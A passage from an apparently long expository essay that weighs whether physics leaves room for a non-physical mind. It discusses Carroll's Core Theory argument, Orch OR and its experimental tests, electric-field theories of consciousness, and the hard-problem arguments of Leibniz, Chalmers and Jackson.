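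In another version of Lowe's account, the immediate causes of every physical event are physical. The wish makes it the case that certain neurons cause the movement, without pushing on any neuron itself. Lowe offers no mechanism, and says that asking for one may assume that all causes are physical. He includes the wish because the causes of a movement, traced backwards, branch into a huge tree of separate nerve events, and he thinks something must explain why these converge on one useful movement. He compares the tree with two unconnected chains of events that happen to meet, as when a falling slate kills a man on his way to a well. But the brain's wiring can explain much of this convergence. Cells that excite one another can activate a whole group after a few of them fire, and cells that add up evidence can start a movement when the total reaches a threshold.

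In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb proposes that minds work by double prevention, in which one event stops another from preventing an effect. For example, a rock is flying towards a vase with a barrier in the way, and someone presses a button that blows up the barrier, so the rock breaks the vase. The person supplied none of the energy that broke the vase, but it would have survived if they hadn't pressed the button. Similarly, a woman wants coffee but also wants to sit still. Her wish to sit still would have stopped her neurons from moving her arm, but her stronger wish for coffee blocks it. On Gibb's account, the wish for coffee acts only on the other wish, so it transfers no energy to the brain, yet her arm would not have moved without it.

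The obvious objection is that without the wish for coffee, the wish to sit still would have to stop a neuron, which is the kind of non-physical influence Gibb was trying to avoid. She answers that this never happens, because whatever brain event prepares the arm to move also produces the wish for coffee, so the blocking wish is always present when it is needed.

This makes the theory compatible with physics, but also untestable. If brain events always produce the right wishes, every neuron behaves as it would if there were no non-physical wishes. Tiehen, in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, makes the same point with billiard balls. He imagines a ghostly substance that would stop a ball from reaching the pocket, and a second substance that always stops the first. The game looks normal, although the ball reaches the pocket only because of the second substance. Tiehen concludes that no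 set of facts about physics logically entails closure without the further claim that nothing else exists. That is true, but the same claim would be needed in any other subject. Astronomers cannot prove that there aren't two spirits acting on the planets and always cancelling each other out, and they don't treat this as a problem for astronomy.

### How directly has anyone tested closure in brains?

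If energy conservation cannot settle the question alone, the case for closure depends on neuroscience, as Pitts recommends. He cites David L. Wilson's (1999) calculation of the least a non-physical mind would have to do to influence a neuron. Wilson considered opening sodium channels directly, triggering the release of transmitter, opening receptor channels and altering neuromodulation. In each case the disturbance was larger than quantum uncertainty allows, so the mind would have to break physical laws rather than act within the randomness they permit. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke, a Christian who rejected substance dualism, thought the evidence from neuroscience as a whole made "a truly formidable challenge" to it. He considered dualism even remotely defensible only if the soul acts on the brain for a few special purposes, such as free will.

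Wilson calculated how big a violation would be, but nobody has searched living brains for one that size. Measuring energy across the whole body is far too crude. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner kept dogs in a chamber that measured heat, and found that they gave off as much energy as they got from their food, to within about 1%. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so a 1% error would be one watt. Opening a sodium channel takes very roughly one electron volt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, so one watt could open about six billion billion channels every second. A mind could control a brain with a tiny fraction of that power, which Rubner's method would not detect.

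Experiments on single cells are much more sensitive, and neurons in slices of cortex fire so repeatably that little variation is left for an extra force to cause. But dualists would not expect a mind to act on a slice in a dish. In an animal that is making a decision, neurons respond differently from one trial to the next. Experimenters cannot tell how much of this variation comes from inputs they have not recorded, so a small mental influence would look like noise.

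Nobody has yet done the direct test for a separate mental force, which is to check whether all of a neuron's inputs during a decision account for its firing. The evidence against such a force is indirect, but there is a lot of it. Physiologists have studied thousands of kinds of cell and molecule in many species, including cells from the human cortex, and every event they have explained in detail has had a physical explanation. A dualist has to suppose that all the exceptions are in what physiologists have not yet examined.

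### The Core Theory argument

Physicists have another reason to doubt that the exceptions exist, and it does not depend on examining brains. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Sean Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know the laws governing everything a brain is made of. These laws make up the Core Theory, which describes electrons, protons, neutrons, light and the forces between them, including gravity when it is weak. The theory does not cover black holes, the Big Bang or dark matter, but Carroll argues that a brain is nothing like these.

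Physicists define the theory's range by the amount of energy that interacting particles exchange. Collider experiments have confirmed it for exchanges of up to about 10¹¹ eV. Inside a living body, exchanges stay below 10² eV, and most are far smaller. An ion that crosses a resting membrane at −75 mV gains or loses 0.075 eV, and breaking a typical chemical bond takes a few eV. For the theory to fail in the brain because of the energies involved, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of a billion.

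An undiscovered particle or field could still exist, but it could not have much effect on a brain. In quantum field theory, the framework behind the Core Theory, a particle that can push on electrons can also appear when electrons collide, and the stronger the push, the more often it appears. Experimenters would already have found anything that pushed hard enough to affect a neuron. Any particle they have missed must interact with ordinary matter too weakly, or over too short a distance, to affect the brain.

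If ordinary particles had mental states of their own, the physical effects would be large. Carroll imagines electrons that can be either happy or sad, independently of their physical state. The rate of a collision depends on how many different states its products can be in. Electrons have two spin states, and calculations that count two match the experiments. If each electron could also be happy or sad, there would be four states, and the rates would be clearly different. Chemistry would change as well. Two electrons can share the lowest energy level of an atom because they can have opposite spins, and with four states, four electrons could share it.

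One reply is that all electrons are in the same mental state, but then that state makes no difference to what any of them does. Another is that mental states are unlike physical ones and do not count in these calculations. Carroll responds that someone would then have to explain what mental states are like.

Carroll also considers the number of particles in a brain, about 10²⁷, far more than any collider experiment involves. Particle physicists care more about how densely the particles are packed. Carroll measures this using the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, which is roughly the scale at which new quantum effects involving electrons appear. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains about 10³² cubes of that width, so there is only about one particle for every 100,000 cubes. By this standard the brain is "practically empty space". Its neighbouring atoms do touch,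 so a chemist would consider it full, but the Core Theory includes chemistry.

### What a rival would have to write down

Given the state of a brain, the Core Theory's equations specify how it will change, apart from the element of chance in quantum measurements. This leaves no role for a separate mind. Carroll concludes that anyone who thinks such a mind makes a difference has to change the equations, and should say exactly how. He suggests two places where they might be changed.

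One is the rule for quantum probabilities. For each possible outcome *a* of a measurement, quantum mechanics gives a number called the amplitude, ψₐ. The Born rule turns it into a probability:

p(a) = |ψₐ|²

A rival could replace this with

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

where Mₐ stands for something mental and f is a new rule that combines the two. Suppose that the ordinary rule gives a synapse a 30% chance of releasing its transmitter when a spike arrives, and that the woman's wish for coffee raises this to 40%. Her wish would then make a movement more likely, and experiments on equipment without a mind would never detect the change.

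In principle, the difference would be easy to see in her brain. Over 1,000 spikes, the ordinary rule predicts about 300 releases, give or take 15, and the new one predicts 400. But nobody can calculate the 30% release probability from the laws of physics. Physiologists measure how often a synapse releases transmitter and take that as its probability, so the figure would already include any effect of the mind. To isolate that effect, they would have to compare the same synapse with and without the wish, while keeping everything physical about it the same.

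The other place for a change is in the properties of particles. The mass m and charge q of an electron could depend on its situation S:

m → m(S), q → q(S)

If S included the woman's state of mind, her wish could speed up or slow down reactions in her brain. Changing masses and charges would also disrupt the conservation of energy and momentum, so anyone proposing a rival theory would have to say whether some mental store of energy and momentum makes up the difference.

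Either formula is easy to write, but to turn it into a theory, a dualist would have to specify what Mₐ or S is, how it changes over time, and what f is, while ensuring that the probabilities still add up to one. No dualist has done this. Carroll asks only for what physicists must provide when they propose a new particle. However, his demand does not by itself show that the existing theory is true in brains. Galvani was right that animal electricity existed, even though he had no equation for it. But he had observed a frog twitching, and dualists have no comparable observation.

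Changing the Born rule is also different from using quantum physics as it stands. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory of consciousness, for instance, has a purely physical rule for when quantum states collapse.

The remaining option Carroll considers is that consciousness doesn't change the equations of physics and has no effect on what anybody does. He objects that crying at a funeral and arguing about consciousness are both behaviour, so this kind of consciousness would have nothing to do with either.

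### Laws that apply only in complex systems

Strong emergence is the most serious objection to Carroll's argument. On this view, matter organised in a certain way follows extra laws. For example, the masses and charges of electrons might shift slightly once a system's integrated information passed some threshold. The Core Theory would then correctly describe every laboratory collision but not the brain.

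Carroll admits that existing data do not exclude a law that applies only to complicated arrangements of many particles, because colliders test only a few at a time. He rejects such a law because it would overturn a basic principle of quantum field theory, that what happens to a field at one point depends only on the fields at and immediately around that point. Whether an electron is part of a thinking person or a rock can therefore affect it only through the fields around it. Bacteria can behave differently in a crowd because each has internal machinery that detects chemicals from the others, but an electron has no such machinery.

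This is a strong argument from the structure of a very successful theory, but it is still an extrapolation. Some evidence from larger systems supports it. The same quantum mechanics that describes single atoms also describes metals, crystals and superconductors, which have more than 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre. Living brains provide a little evidence too. MRI scanners make hydrogen nuclei resonate in a magnetic field. In the brains of people who are awake and thinking, the hydrogen nuclei in water resonate at the same frequency as those in a bottle of water, to within a few parts per million. If thinking altered the properties of these nuclei by much more than that, radiologists would have noticed. This tests only one kind of particle, and a strong emergentist could say that the new law affects others.

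Strong emergentists have also lost an example before. In 1925 Broad thought that even chemistry might be strongly emergent, since nobody could work out the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Within two years physicists had used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms, and chemists now calculate the properties of many compounds from their electrons and nuclei. Broad had mistaken a gap in knowledge for a limit on what physics could explain. It doesn't follow that physics will explain the mind too, but chemistry was the best example strong emergentists had outside biology and psychology.

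Most scientists assume that large-scale events depend entirely on smaller-scale ones. Emily Adlam (2024) questions this assumption in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*. In quantum field theory, the measured strengths of forces depend on the scale at which experimenters probe them, and physicists have equations that convert the values at one scale into those at another. Adlam argues that, except at certain special points, these equations work equally well in both directions. If so, they don't require small-scale physics to determine large-scale physics, and some of the smallest-scale physics might depend on what happens at larger scales.

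Adlam's proposal gives little support to a separate mental force. She says that even if large things did not always depend on small ones, mental events might still be reducible to physical events. She is also mainly concerned with distances far smaller than an atom. Carroll's argument requires only that the Core Theory give the right answers at the energies found in brains, whatever deeper physics underlies it and whether or not the smallest things are the most fundamental.

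Carroll was responding to Philip Goff's book *Galileo's Error* (2019). Goff denies that we must either change the equations or accept that consciousness does nothing. He is a panpsychist, who believes that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter. He argues that physics describes how an electron behaves but not its intrinsic nature, which may be a very simple form of consciousness. The equations would then be correct as they stand, and consciousness would produce the behaviour they describe.

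Carroll objects that if a physical state always brings the same mental state, which always leads to the same behaviour, physicists can leave out the mental state and predict just as well. That is true, but Goff introduces consciousness because he finds it "very unsatisfying" simply to declare that experiences are brain states, not to improve predictions. This form of panpsychism adds no force and implies no causal gap, so even if Goff is right, every neuron in the woman's arm and brain fires exactly when the Core Theory predicts.

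## Proposals that quantum effects or electric fields are the missing part

The usual account of neurons could be missing something physical, either a known effect that biologists have neglected or new physics. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory of consciousness, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), needs new physics because it relies on a process that is not part of current quantum mechanics. Theories that place memory or consciousness in the brain's electric fields need only electromagnetism, which is already part of the Core Theory. So if Orch OR is true, the wide claim about brain signalling is false, but a correct field theory would disprove only the narrow claim.

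### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, started from a theorem about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. If a formal system is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. For a system F, this "Gödel sentence" amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".

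The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces the argument to J. R. Lucas, who claimed in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind is not a computer. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out Penrose's version.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
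3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. So she knows something that the system supposed to capture her reasoning cannot prove, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 is the weak one, because a computer can also prove that *if* F is consistent, then F's Gödel sentence is true. The mathematician can do more than the computer only if she knows that her own reasoning is consistent, and mathematicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege trusted his system of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, argues that the theorem alone does not rule out that minds are machines, and says that Gödel thought so too.

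Penrose accepted the Gödel argument that human understanding is beyond any computer. Since a computer can in principle simulate the known laws of physics, apart from their element of chance, he concluded that the brain must use an undiscovered law. If the Gödel argument fails, so does this reason for proposing Orch OR, though the theory could still be true.

### Collapse in microtubules

Penrose looked for the missing law in quantum measurement. A particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more positions, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one. Physicists disagree about what happens in between. Penrose proposed that a superposition collapses by itself, without a measurement, because each arrangement of matter curves space and time differently and the combination is unstable. It lasts for about:

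t ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy needed to pull the two arrangements of mass apart. A larger mass or a wider separation increases E, so the collapse happens sooner. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, E is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature.

Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that give a cell its shape and serve as tracks for transport inside it. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. According to Orch OR, many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together, the cell's activity "orchestrates" them, and each collapse is a moment of experience that also influences when neurons fire.

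In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, a superposition that includes more tubulins collapses sooner. According to Ma and Wang's *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), they first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds to fit brain rhythms of 40 cycles per second. This required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. In 2014 they turned to much faster collapses. If collapse takes a ten-millionth of a second, the superposition has to survive only briefly, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins. To explain why perception is so much slower, Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubule vibrations of slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

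### How long a superposition could last

The surroundings constantly disturb a superposition in the brain. When a water molecule bounces off an ion, its path afterwards depends on where the ion was, and this is enough to make a superposition of two positions behave like ordinary uncertainty about which position the ion is in. Physicists call this loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. Orch OR requires the tubulins' superposition to collapse by Penrose's mechanism before decoherence destroys it.

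Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long they would have. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane. Collisions would end this in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a microtubule, he considered a single nearby ion and obtained:

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

τ is the decoherence time, ε₀ the electric constant, a the distance to the ion, m its mass, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, N the number of charges in the superposition, q the charge of an electron, and s the distance between the two superposed positions. With s at least as large as the tube's diameter, τ is about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

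Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Tegmark's model was not Orch OR. He had assumed an electrical disturbance in two places at once along the tube. In Orch OR, each tubulin is in two shapes at once, and its atomic nuclei need to separate only by about their own width. This separation, s, is a few femtometres, roughly ten million times smaller than Tegmark assumed, and a smaller s gives a longer decoherence time, τ. They also corrected for how electric charge is arranged in tubulin, and argued that ordered water and a protein gel around the tubes could further protect the quantum state.

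| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Microtubule superposition (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| The same, corrected (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with ordered water and gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Brain activity, for comparison (Tegmark) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark about whole neurons. They show that his figure for microtubules does not apply to their theory, but their own figure is not reliable either. They point out that his formula wrongly makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, yet they use a modified version of it to get 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. The longest times depend on protection that nobody has demonstrated in a neuron. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, still concluded that superpositions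 in the brain would be many orders of magnitude too short-lived to affect thought.

### The underground search for collapse radiation

Experimenters have also tested the collapse itself. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose say their theory uses the Diósi–Penrose scheme. The physicist Lajos Diósi had developed an idea similar to Penrose's. In Diósi's version, collapses keep giving particles tiny random pushes. Charged particles emit radiation when pushed, so all ordinary matter should emit very faint radiation.

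Sandro Donadi and his colleagues, who included Diósi, looked for this glow with a germanium detector under about 1,400 metres of rock at Gran Sasso in Italy. They reported in 2021 that two months of data showed no clear excess over ordinary background radioactivity. The predicted amount of glow depends on how widely the theory spreads out the mass of each nucleus. To fit the data, the spread must be at least 54 picometres (trillionths of a metre), which rules out the simplest version of the theory because it gives about 5 picometres for germanium.

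This is also a problem for the reply to Tegmark. If a nucleus's mass is spread over 54 picometres, moving it by a few femtometres hardly changes the distribution of mass, so E becomes tiny. The formula Hagan and colleagues give for partly separated spheres implies that collapse would take more than a trillion times longer. A wider separation would speed up both collapse and decoherence. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and others concluded that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest version of the scheme.

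Penrose replied that collapse need not produce radiation, and that he was working on a version in which it does not. The experiment cannot exclude that version, but until he specifies it fully, Orch OR has no detailed account of the collapse it depends on.

### Rats, mice and isoflurane

If consciousness happens in microtubules, anaesthetics should work at least partly by disturbing them, and a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They exposed each rat to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane and timed how long it took before the rat, when turned on its back, failed to get up within 30 seconds. They did this in several sessions before and after injecting epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises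 microtubules and reaches the brain. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to reach this point (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). The people timing them did not know when the rats had received the drug.

A serious weakness of the design is that every session with epothilone B came after every session without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance added at most 40 seconds, which they considered too little to explain the result. But when they left out eight unusual sessions, the interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain the whole delay. Four other rats, which never received epothilone B, also took 69 seconds longer by the end of about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia. Other comparisons in the study showed no tolerance, or even the reverse, so epothilone B may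 have had some effect. A group of rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have helped to settle whether it did.

*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025) reports the opposite result in later experiments with a closely related stabiliser, epothilone D.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane at which half the mice lost the reflex | Same measure with saline |
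|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D made the mice *easier* to anaesthetise, and so did vinblastine, which has the opposite effect on microtubules. Only paclitaxel, which reaches the brain poorly, made them slightly harder to anaesthetise. The mice received repeated doses over weeks, whereas most of the rats had a single injection, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Even so, Ma and Wang overstate the similarity when they say the mouse study "broadly replicated" the rat result. Both studies suggest that microtubule drugs can change how animals respond to isoflurane, but not that stabilising microtubules protects consciousness.

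Neither result needs a quantum explanation. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials for synapses and mitochondria, which supply energy. A drug that changes this transport could change how well synapses work, and so how easily an anaesthetic silences them. Khan and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but point to evidence that isoflurane weakens synapses through other proteins. *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity* (Dubey, Datta and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the transport explanation. Young zebrafish without a motor protein that carries mitochondria along microtubules were more sensitive than normal to propofol and etomidate, less sensitive to dexmedetomidine, and no different with ketamine. The experiment did not include isoflurane, but it shows that interfering with transport can alter the effects of anaesthetics.

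### Wiest's case for the theory

Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, defends Orch OR on wider grounds in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). He notes that the potency of inhaled anaesthetics closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, and that half a dose of one plus half a dose of another works like a full dose, even if the two affect ion channels quite differently. He thinks this suggests that they share a single main target, and computer models suggest that binding to tubulin could reproduce the pattern. He accepts that GABA receptors contribute to isoflurane's effect. Even if microtubules were the main target, that would not show that they matter because of quantum effects.

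He also cites direct evidence of quantum effects. When experimenters use ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, the energy spreads further along the microtubule than simple hopping between molecules would explain. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane. The effect may well be real, but the energy travels less than the length of one tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, while Orch OR requires billions of tubulins in thousands of neurons to share a single quantum state.

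A third line of evidence comes from brain scans. In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported an MRI signal that followed the heartbeat in awake people and faded when they fell asleep. They argued that the signal could arise only if something in the brain was entangled, meaning its parts shared one quantum state. A critic replied that the brain pulsing with each heartbeat could produce a similar signal. According to Ma and Wang, no independent group has published a replication.

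Wiest wants a quantum theory mainly to explain the unity of experience. A person who sees a red apple experiences its colour and shape together, although different parts of the brain process them. Wiest argues that in classical physics a whole, such as a tornado, is never more than its parts acting on their neighbours, whereas entangled particles have a joint state that cannot be broken down into a separate state for each particle. Tegmark thinks there is no such problem, because a pattern spread across many neurons can be as real as a wave on the sea. Entanglement is also very common in nature, so it cannot by itself explain why a brain has unified experiences and a piece of metal presumably has none.

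Work published in 2026 has not produced the missing evidence. The review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living animal. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, which defends the theory, accepts that entanglement between microtubules in different neurons "has yet to be proven". *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes measuring coherence in microtubules directly and predicts that ordinary doses of anaesthetics will reversibly weaken their shared fluorescence. This would test whether anaesthetics disturb these effects, but a positive result in isolated microtubules would not show that the effects produce consciousness.

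### A quantum proposal without new physics

Some quantum theories of the mind need no change to the laws of physics. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that neurons might use the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which interact so weakly with their surroundings that they could stay entangled for seconds or longer. Clusters of calcium and phosphate would carry the spins into different neurons and help make those neurons release transmitter together. Because this proposal uses only standard quantum mechanics, it would fit the wide claim.

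Fisher's idea also predicts that atoms of the same element can affect the brain differently if their nuclear spins differ, even though they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which removing calcium from the fluid in mouse brains deepened anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed this equally well whether or not its nuclei had spin, which counts against Fisher's idea. However, xenon atoms with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it. Spin may therefore affect some reactions in the brain, but nobody has observed entangled clusters there.

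### How electric fields affect neurons

The evidence that electric fields influence neurons is much better. When ions enter one part of a cell and leave from another, current flows through the fluid outside and creates small differences in voltage. If many neighbouring cells are active together, these differences add up to a field that can affect the membranes of other cells without a synapse, an effect physiologists call ephaptic coupling.

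The fields are weak. In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick reported fields of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre in the cortex of anaesthetised ferrets. A resting membrane has 75 millivolts across five millionths of a millimetre, which makes its field several million times stronger. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and his colleagues applied weak fields to neurons in slices of rat cortex, which changed the voltage inside the cell body by less than half a millivolt. That is far too little to make a resting cell fire, but it can affect when a cell fires if it is already close to its threshold. Fields that oscillated fewer than eight times a second had the strongest influence on timing.

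Some electric field effects are larger. Smell-sensing neurons on a fly's antenna sit in small groups inside hairs, and strong activity in one neuron can silence its neighbour although no synapse connects them. In 2019 Dominique Durand's group reported slow waves of activity that crossed a complete cut through a slice of mouse hippocampus, as long as the two pieces were almost touching. No spike or transmitter signal could have crossed the cut in the normal way. These findings show that a model containing only spikes, synapses and transmitters leaves out some effects of ordinary electromagnetism.

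### Memory and consciousness in the field

Some scientists give fields a much larger role. Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist, has argued since the early 2000s that consciousness *is* the brain's electromagnetic field, or the part of it that can influence neurons. Information is scattered among billions of neurons, but the field combines it in one physical thing, which he thinks explains the unity of experience. In his theory, the field affects what neurons do in deliberate actions, while habits depend only on the wiring between neurons. He cites evidence that awareness often accompanies synchronised firing, which strengthens the field.

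Synchronised spikes also have a stronger effect through synapses, because they arrive together and their effects add up, so the evidence McFadden cites fits the ordinary account equally well. Synchrony and field strength are also very high in some epileptic seizures in which people lose consciousness. McFadden replies that what matters is the information in the field, which is low during a seizure, but the neurons' firing also contains little information then.

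Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller make a narrower claim, about memories that last a few seconds. In 2022 they analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a location. The neurons involved varied from trial to trial, but the electric field calculated from the recordings was more consistent. Pinotsis and Miller suggested that the field keeps the memory stable even as the neurons involved change, and in 2023 they reported statistical evidence that the field guides the neurons.

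A field sums the activity of many cells, so it would be steadier than any one of them even if it had no effect on them. Pinotsis and Miller also estimated the field from the same electrodes that recorded the neural activity. Their result is consistent with fields helping to coordinate cells while a memory is held briefly, but it does not show that the field stores the memory. Evidence from deep cooling rules out the field as the store of long-term memories.

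### Changing the field without changing the cells

The obvious test is to alter the field, leave the cells alone and see whether memory or experience changes. Psychologists tried something like this in the 1950s to test Wolfgang Köhler's theory that people perceive shapes by means of electric currents spreading through the cortex. Lashley and his colleagues laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and inserted gold pins into another's to distort any such currents. Both monkeys could still tell patterns apart. Roger Sperry's group obtained similar results in cats with metal wires and insulating plates. This is good evidence against Köhler's theory, but the metal may have disturbed the fields only near it, so later field theories could still be consistent with these results.

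Applying a field from outside doesn't isolate its effects either. Fröhlich and McCormick applied a field to slices of ferret cortex, using a computer to make the field follow the tissue's own activity. A field that reinforced the natural one made the slow rhythm more regular, and an opposing field made it less regular. The field changed the rhythm by changing the voltage of the cells, which both McFadden and a neuroscientist who thinks only the cells matter would predict.

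Suppose someone could change the electric field in a woman's brain as she smelled coffee, while every neuron went on behaving exactly as before. If the smell changed, she could not say so, because saying so would require her neurons to fire differently. If the field did change her neurons, nobody could tell whether the field or the cells had changed the smell. Experiments can therefore measure how much fields influence neurons, but they may never be able to show that experience is in the field and not in the cells that produce it.

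### The same question about experience

Even if one of these theories were entirely correct, the explanatory gap would remain. Carroll observes that Penrose and Hameroff's approach answers questions about first-person experience no differently from other physical accounts. A collapsing quantum state is still a physical state, so someone who cannot see why neurons firing should feel like anything will have the same trouble with the collapse of quantum states in tubulins. Ma and Wang similarly note that Orch OR does not specify which collapses would accompany seeing red.

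Wiest accepts that physics alone does not explain consciousness. He also assumes that basic physical things have a property that is not itself conscious but can become conscious when they combine in the right way. In his version, this property does not act on matter. Quantum mechanics helps him explain how a large number of these properties could form a single experience, but he has to assume that they exist.

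## Whether explaining what the brain does explains experience

If neuroscientists could one day account for every spike in the woman's brain as she smells the coffee and takes hold of the cup, using only known physics, there would be no gaps left in the chain of causes or in our knowledge of it. Many philosophers think this account would still not explain why the coffee smells of anything to her, and some of them conclude that physicalism is false.

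### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, begun in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

The visitor's failure to find perception in Leibniz's mill proves little by itself. Someone walking through a giant computer that was playing chess would see only switches opening and closing, but could work out from the wiring diagram and the program that the machine was threatening a queen. Leibniz also used "perception" for states we are unaware of, and machines can now do some of what those states do, such as telling faces apart. According to Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, it is unclear how the argument works, and some readers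 think it depends on the unity of the perceiver.

Later philosophers have improved the argument by letting the visitor know what every part does, and by asking only about experience.

### The easy problems and the hard problem

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, separates the "easy problems" of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems are to explain how a brain tells stimuli apart, combines information, reports on its own states and controls behaviour. They are easy only in the sense that researchers know what would count as a solution, which is to find the mechanism that performs the function and show how it works. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies these functions. Chalmers argues that no physical account can solve it:

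1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

The first premise is that physics describes only structure and change. Physicists describe particles and fields by where they are, by quantities such as mass and charge, and by laws for how these change. They define the quantities by what they do, so mass, for example, is resistance to acceleration. Scientists can derive a great deal of chemistry and biology from such descriptions, but the results are also only structure and change. The Hodgkin–Huxley equation, a typical case, contains voltages, currents and rates, and its solution is a pulse with a certain shape and speed.

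If Chalmers is right about this, the explanatory gap is not due only to the brain's complexity. Thomas Nagel suggested in 1974 that we might be like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy, and that a revolution in our concepts might one day show how experience could be physical. Chalmers answers that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and new laws. He is generalising from existing physics, and future physics might not fit the pattern. Still, anyone who expects it not to should have some idea of how a new discovery about neurons could differ in kind from all the earlier ones.

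The second premise relies on Levine's point that the firing of C-fibres explains what pain does but not how it feels. To show a further consequence, he imagined aliens who wince and avoid injury as we do but have hydraulic nerves, rather like Descartes's machine, with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel none, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, in which case they do. Levine could think of no evidence that would decide between these. If we understood why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could check whether the opening of D-valves had the same feature.

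Functionalists think a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so they would say the aliens are in pain. Ned Block objected that the whole population of China could in principle act out the same pattern of causes and effects, and the nation might still feel nothing.

### What Mary learns

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, turned the same intuition into an argument about facts. He first described Fred, who always sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Physiologists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain without finding out what the extra colour looks like. The more famous example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white television, including how light from the sky leads people to say "The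 sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing colours.
2. When she leaves, she learns a new fact, which is what it is like to see red.
3. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

The case has a real-life parallel. Chalmers mentions Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision although his own eyes had no cones, the cells that distinguish colours.

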